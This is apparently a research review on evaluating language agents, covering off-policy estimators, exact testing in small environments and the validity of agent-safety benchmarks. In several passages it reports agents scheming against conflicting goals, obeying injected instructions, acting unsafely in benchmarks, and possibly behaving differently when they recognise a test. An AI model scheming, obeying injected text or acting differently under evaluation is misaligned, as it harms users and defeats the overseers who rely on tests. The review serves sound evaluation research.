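The tests covered WebShop, the simulated household ALFWorld, the simulated laboratory ScienceWorld and HotpotQA, where an agent answers questions by searching. For each target agent, the methods ranked five versions that took between 0% and 100% of their actions at random. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the results of real rollouts. Fitted Q evaluation, another form of the direct method, learns action values from the logs. The "Randomness rule" column, which is not from the paper, shows the result of ignoring all data and assuming that more random actions mean a lower score.

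| Benchmark | ADWM | Randomness rule | Direct method | Fitted Q evaluation | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.21 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.70 | 0.00 |
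| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, two agents together | 0.81 | – | −0.45 | 0.12 | −0.64 | −0.52 | 0.13 |

ADWM is the only method tested with a positive correlation in every row, averaging 0.82. But it never beats the randomness rule, which averages 0.95 over the first five rows. In its standard form, fitted Q evaluation automatically predicts a lower score for more random actions, which gave it a correlation of about 0.9 everywhere. Liu and colleagues removed this effect as an artefact. The last row is the most informative because it involves two different agents, but it again includes five levels of randomness for each.

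The baselines were also weak. The direct method's value model did not depend on the target policy, so it gave all five versions the same score. Fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent would choose the action with the highest predicted value, because the actual probabilities were unavailable. The doubly robust estimator combined this value model with approximate ratios for logs recorded at temperature zero. Neither the value model nor the ratios were correct, so the estimator's theoretical guarantee did not apply. Some of its estimates reached 6 × 10²⁰, although the score cannot exceed 1.

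#### Errors in the estimated scores

ADWM's estimates of the scores themselves are far too high. Across the 25 single-agent tests, they range from 0.36 to 0.79, while real rollouts scored between 0 and 0.25. The average error is 0.48, compared with 0.08 for always guessing zero. Liu and colleagues state that rank correlation does not measure the accuracy of absolute values, and they give no comparable table for the other methods.

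Several design choices could explain the optimism. The training procedure counted each successful logged rollout five times, and the published algorithm records the highest score predicted at any point in a simulated run. The simulator also had few successes to learn from, since the logs for the first ALFWorld agent contain only about nine in 256 rollouts (3.5%).

The estimates barely respond to large changes in the agent. As the second ALFWorld agent's actions became fully random, its real success rate fell from 25% to zero, while ADWM's estimate fell only from 0.792 to 0.778. The ranking depends on these small differences, so it is unstable. The correlation for this agent ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across individual random seeds. The published 0.80 uses estimates averaged over five seeds.

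The reference values are also uncertain, because they come from only 64 to 128 real episodes per version. On ALFWorld, with 72 episodes, a measured success rate of 15.3% has a standard error of 4.2 points. On WebShop, the versions with 0%, 25% and 50% random actions scored 7.3%, 8.5% and 7.3%, and each difference has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The true order of these versions is therefore unknown, and part of any method's correlation on WebShop is due to chance.

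A tester also cannot judge such a simulator by its prediction errors on held-out logs, because Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between those errors and the accuracy of its policy estimates. The simulator does not save much computing either. Running all five versions of an agent for real took roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and simulating them with five seeds took 75 to 225 minutes. The benefit is that a dangerous agent acts only in simulation.

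There is therefore little evidence that any of these methods can compare real multi-step agents from old logs. The tests of ADWM mainly used randomised versions of a few related models and did not include agents from different model families. Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator for a first ranking, then running a small number of real rollouts on the agents that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart. A tester who can run those rollouts could also use the simulator's predictions, fixed in advance, as value estimates in a control variate, where their errors would not cause bias.

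## What small finite environments show about agents elsewhere

Liu and colleagues needed the true score of each agent version to test their simulator, but they had only estimates from real runs. Five of their six main comparisons ranked just five versions, and the 95% interval for one of these rank correlations ran from −0.91 to 1.00. In a finite environment, a tester can calculate the true scores of as many policies as needed and measure an estimator's errors directly.

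Exact values can also reveal small effects of changing a prompt or model version. Suppose a warning in the prompt lowers policy A's chance of deleting at Start from 5% to 4% and raises its chance of inspecting by the same amount. The harm rate then falls from 2.85% to 2.46%. Calculating this change takes two more prompts, while detecting it by sampling would take about 26,600 rollouts with each version of the prompt. Calculating the probability of a very rare failure takes no longer than calculating that of a common one, provided the action probabilities are accurate. The tester can also calculate the best achievable score, such as the 82% success rate on Frozen Lake.

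### Checking an estimator against a known value

The tester first solves the environment for the target policy's true value, then simulates many separate sets of rollouts using the same action probabilities. Applying the estimator to each set and comparing the results with the true value gives the estimator's bias and variance directly. The share of confidence intervals that contain the true value is the coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

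The table shows these measures for three estimates of policy B's harm rate, which is 2.07%. The faulty model is the one that leaves out whether the agent has inspected the files.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation, 100 rollouts | Coverage, 100 rollouts | Coverage, 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of policy B's own rollouts | 0 | 1.4 points | 87% | 95% |
| Policy A's rollouts with importance weights | 0 | 1.2 points | 83% | 95% |
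| Faulty model fitted to policy A's rollouts | +0.8 points | 1.7 points | 93% | below 1% |

With 100 rollouts, importance sampling has the smallest spread but the worst coverage. In 17% of sets of that size, policy A does no harm or does harm only once, after an unchecked deletion, and the resulting interval is too low. The faulty model has the best coverage because its intervals are wide enough to contain the true value despite the bias. With 10,000 rollouts, its intervals narrow around the wrong value, and almost none contains the true one. A tester therefore needs to measure bias, spread and coverage at several sample sizes.

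### Checks in reinforcement learning

Researchers have used small environments in this way for conventional policies. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) tested intervals on Frozen Lake. The logs came from a policy that took a fifth of its actions at random, and the target was the same policy without the random actions. It drew 200 datasets at each sample size and counted how often the interval contained the true value.

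Coverage of the bootstrap intervals around the direct method was nearly correct with enough data, but far too low with fewer than 50 episodes. Resampling a small dataset produces too little variation. With a single record, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. Adding copies of each record with slightly higher and lower rewards largely corrected the problem. Most intervals based on importance sampling or doubly robust estimation contained the true value far too often or far too rarely.

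*CoinDICE* (2020) tested another type of interval, again with 200 trials per setting, on Frozen Lake and a version of Taxi with 2,000 states. These intervals were narrower than those based on importance sampling, and their coverage was closer to the target. The paper also tested Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and no exact solution. For Reacher, it used the median of many neural networks trained on the logs as the true value for its own method, and the median of many importance sampling estimates as the true value for the competing methods. This test would not have revealed a bias shared by all the networks.

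Some researchers use sampled reference values even in environments small enough to solve. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments, several of them small, and estimated the true values from 10,000 rollouts. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a million episodes in a grid world. Such references are good enough for common outcomes. But if a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 rollouts will contain no example. A million would contain about ten, with a standard error of about a third of the true rate.

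No estimator was consistently best in the comparison by Voloshin and colleagues. The most successful one they recommend, a version of MAGIC, came within 10% of the lowest error in only 30% of conditions. When they withheld part of the state, methods that combine a value model with importance weights did much better than the direct method. A tester who chooses an estimator in a fully visible grid could therefore choose badly for an agent that sees only the output of its last command.

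The size of the environment can matter too. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) tested a way to correct for delayed feedback in training. The correction reduced bias by an average factor of 17.9 in environments with three states and two actions, but by only 4.65 in those with 20 states and eight actions. *CREDO* (2026), which proposes an estimator for training language agents, rightly claims only that its check in a finite model verifies the algebra and the code. The check cannot show how much data the method would save in practice. A failure in a finite environment is more informative, because an estimator that gives wrong answers there has a fault that is unlikely to disappear in larger environments.

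No published study appears to measure an estimator's bias and coverage against exact values for language agents. The nearest work concerns single answers from language models. Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations with independent questions and found that only Bayesian and Wilson intervals, the latter a standard alternative for proportions, had the right coverage in small samples. *CELEUS* (2026) tested intervals for evaluations that stop once the interval is narrow enough. On every dataset, fewer than 5% of its intervals missed the true value at the stopping point, but this does not guarantee the same coverage at earlier points.

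### From an exact value to a prediction

A developer who uses an exact result to predict how a deployed agent will behave assumes that the value is exact, that the tested agent is the deployed one, and that its behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The tester can ensure that the value is exact by meeting the conditions for an exact solution.

Meeting those conditions often means changing the agent. The tester may have to remove its memory, restrict it to a short list of actions or stop it from reasoning before it acts. The last change can matter a lot. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the open model gpt-oss-20b choose one of four moves in a grid world at many points during its reasoning. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25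 of a random guess, and 0.92 in the final quarter. A tester who reads the action probabilities straight after the prompt is therefore evaluating a very different policy from the one the agent follows after reasoning.

Even with an unchanged agent, an exact value describes only the environment that produced it. Using it to predict behaviour elsewhere raises the question of validity, which is whether a score, however precise, supports the conclusion drawn from it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

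They give an example of a score that is exact but nearly meaningless. The benchmark R-Judge asks a model to label records of agent runs as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (here, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690. This figure has no sampling error and is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

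### What a small environment leaves out

A small environment may not give an agent the opportunity or the ability to do harm. An agent in a grid world cannot leak a password, and an agent that never moves can appear perfectly safe, as Mistral did on Frozen Lake. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks. Of these, 34 use simplified sandboxes and only five use containers with real software or live systems. In one benchmark with real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where harm was possible. In an older benchmark, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that realism affects measured safety, but the two benchmarks also used different tasks and models, which could explain the gap.

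Short tasks don't show how an agent's behaviour changes over a long run. If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of doing harm at each step, its chance of doing harm at least once is 0.5% over five steps and 39% over 500. A tester could calculate the second figure from the first only if the chance per step stays the same. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens. Agents on long tasks also summarise their earlier history to save space, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A test that repeats all the instructions at every step cannot detect this failure, and Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tests for it.

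Small changes to the set-up can also have large effects, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. Li and colleagues describe another study in which removing one tool lowered the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing a conflicting goal, from 59% to 3%. A tester can infer little from an exact harm rate for one prompt and one set of tools about the rate for others without measuring how much these details matter.

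An agent may also recognise an artificial grid as a test and behave differently there. It could behave better than in real use, as many people worry, or worse, as the UK AISI incident suggests. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 treated real targets as simulated.

Testers can address some of these objections by solving many small environments that differ in wording, length or available actions. If the harm rate changes greatly between them, testers have little reason to expect any one value to hold elsewhere. Gross ran an exact test of this kind on six networks written for two taxi deliveries, and two of them never completed a third delivery. Stable results across many variations would be more encouraging, but they would not show how agents respond to features that every small environment lacks.

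### Do safety scores carry over between tests?

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads (prompt injection). ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how closely the four benchmarks agreed in ranking the 11 models with complete results. W is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.25 for four unrelated ones. It was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign of agreement.

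This is weak evidence that the rankings are unrelated. With 11 models, W would have to exceed about 0.46 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed modest agreement. Most benchmarks used only 50 to 80 samples per model. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models tied at zero, which leaves almost nothing to rank. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.20 instead of 0.10, which is still no sign of agreement.

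The AgentDojo scores are a more serious concern. In the published figures, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed none of the 50 injected instructions in InjecAgent but practically all of the 250 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo attack rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking is backwards. Reversing it raises W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01), which would be clear agreement. Li and colleagues consider the 100% rates genuine because the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but they would rank just as similarly if the score were reversed. Until someone checks the scoring, the study can't be used to determine whether safety rankings agree.

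Some of the disagreement does not depend on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 6% on AgentHarm, but they broke constraints in 12% and 45% of ODCV-Bench runs, respectively. The 95% intervals for these two rates are far apart.

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues covered up to 22 models, each run once per benchmark. Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, labelling 96% of them unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so low ability may have contributed to its good score.

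The audit also shows that correlations from a small set of models can easily be misleading. Among the first seven models, safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless records had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Among all 18, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the share expected from unrelated rankings. The 18-model result is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models could move it to between −0.22 and +0.39.

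One score did correlate with results on a separate test. After an adjustment for general knowledge, models that were safer on AgentHarm also tended to be safer when harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so a safety score may predict behaviour in a closely related test even if it predicts little about other kinds of risk.

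Neither study included a finite environment or compared scores with harm in real use. Testing whether a finite environment has predictive value would require each agent's exact harm rate in that environment and its measured harm rate in a realistic setting, for a range of agents. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 agents, and detecting one of 0.3 would take about 85. Noise in the realistic measurements would raise both numbers.

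### Knowing the state and acting on it

A small environment can be useful even if it doesn't predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a tester who controls everything else can isolate the effect of one change. Okcu and colleagues do both. They test whether a language agent makes bad moves because it misreads its situation or because it fails to act on information it has. This is hard to determine on a real computer because nobody has a list of the correct actions.

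Their 9 × 9 grid contains a key, a locked door and a goal. There are 142 possible states, and the best moves in each are known. Every prompt showed gpt-oss-20b the full grid and whether it held the key, but no earlier moves. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They used probes, small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity, to estimate what information the model held about its state. From its choices, they inferred a value g for each possible next state s′. The belief–action gap for a move a is

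R = maxₐ′ E[g(s′) | a′] − E[g(s′) | a]

where E averages over the states that the probes consider possible. The gap is zero if the model makes the best move according to its own inferred information and preferences.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Better knowledge of the state does not seem to explain the improvement, because the probes' estimates of the state became less precise. The size of the drop is uncertain because only the environment is known exactly, while the probes and the inferred values are estimates. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. The inferred values predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

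Comparisons with the known best moves are easier to interpret. The model's preferred move often changed during its reasoning. Among the changes where the researchers also asked the model about the grid, 161 were from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, the model answered all six questions about its current state correctly both before and after the switch. As far as the six questions can show, such mistakes therefore don't always come from misreading the state.

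Okcu and colleagues also inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct. When the model's original choice had a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the suggestion's content must have caused most of the switches. They tested only one model and limit their conclusions to this grid. A tester could insert similar suggestions into a coding agent's reasoning and see whether its next command changes, even without knowing which command is best.
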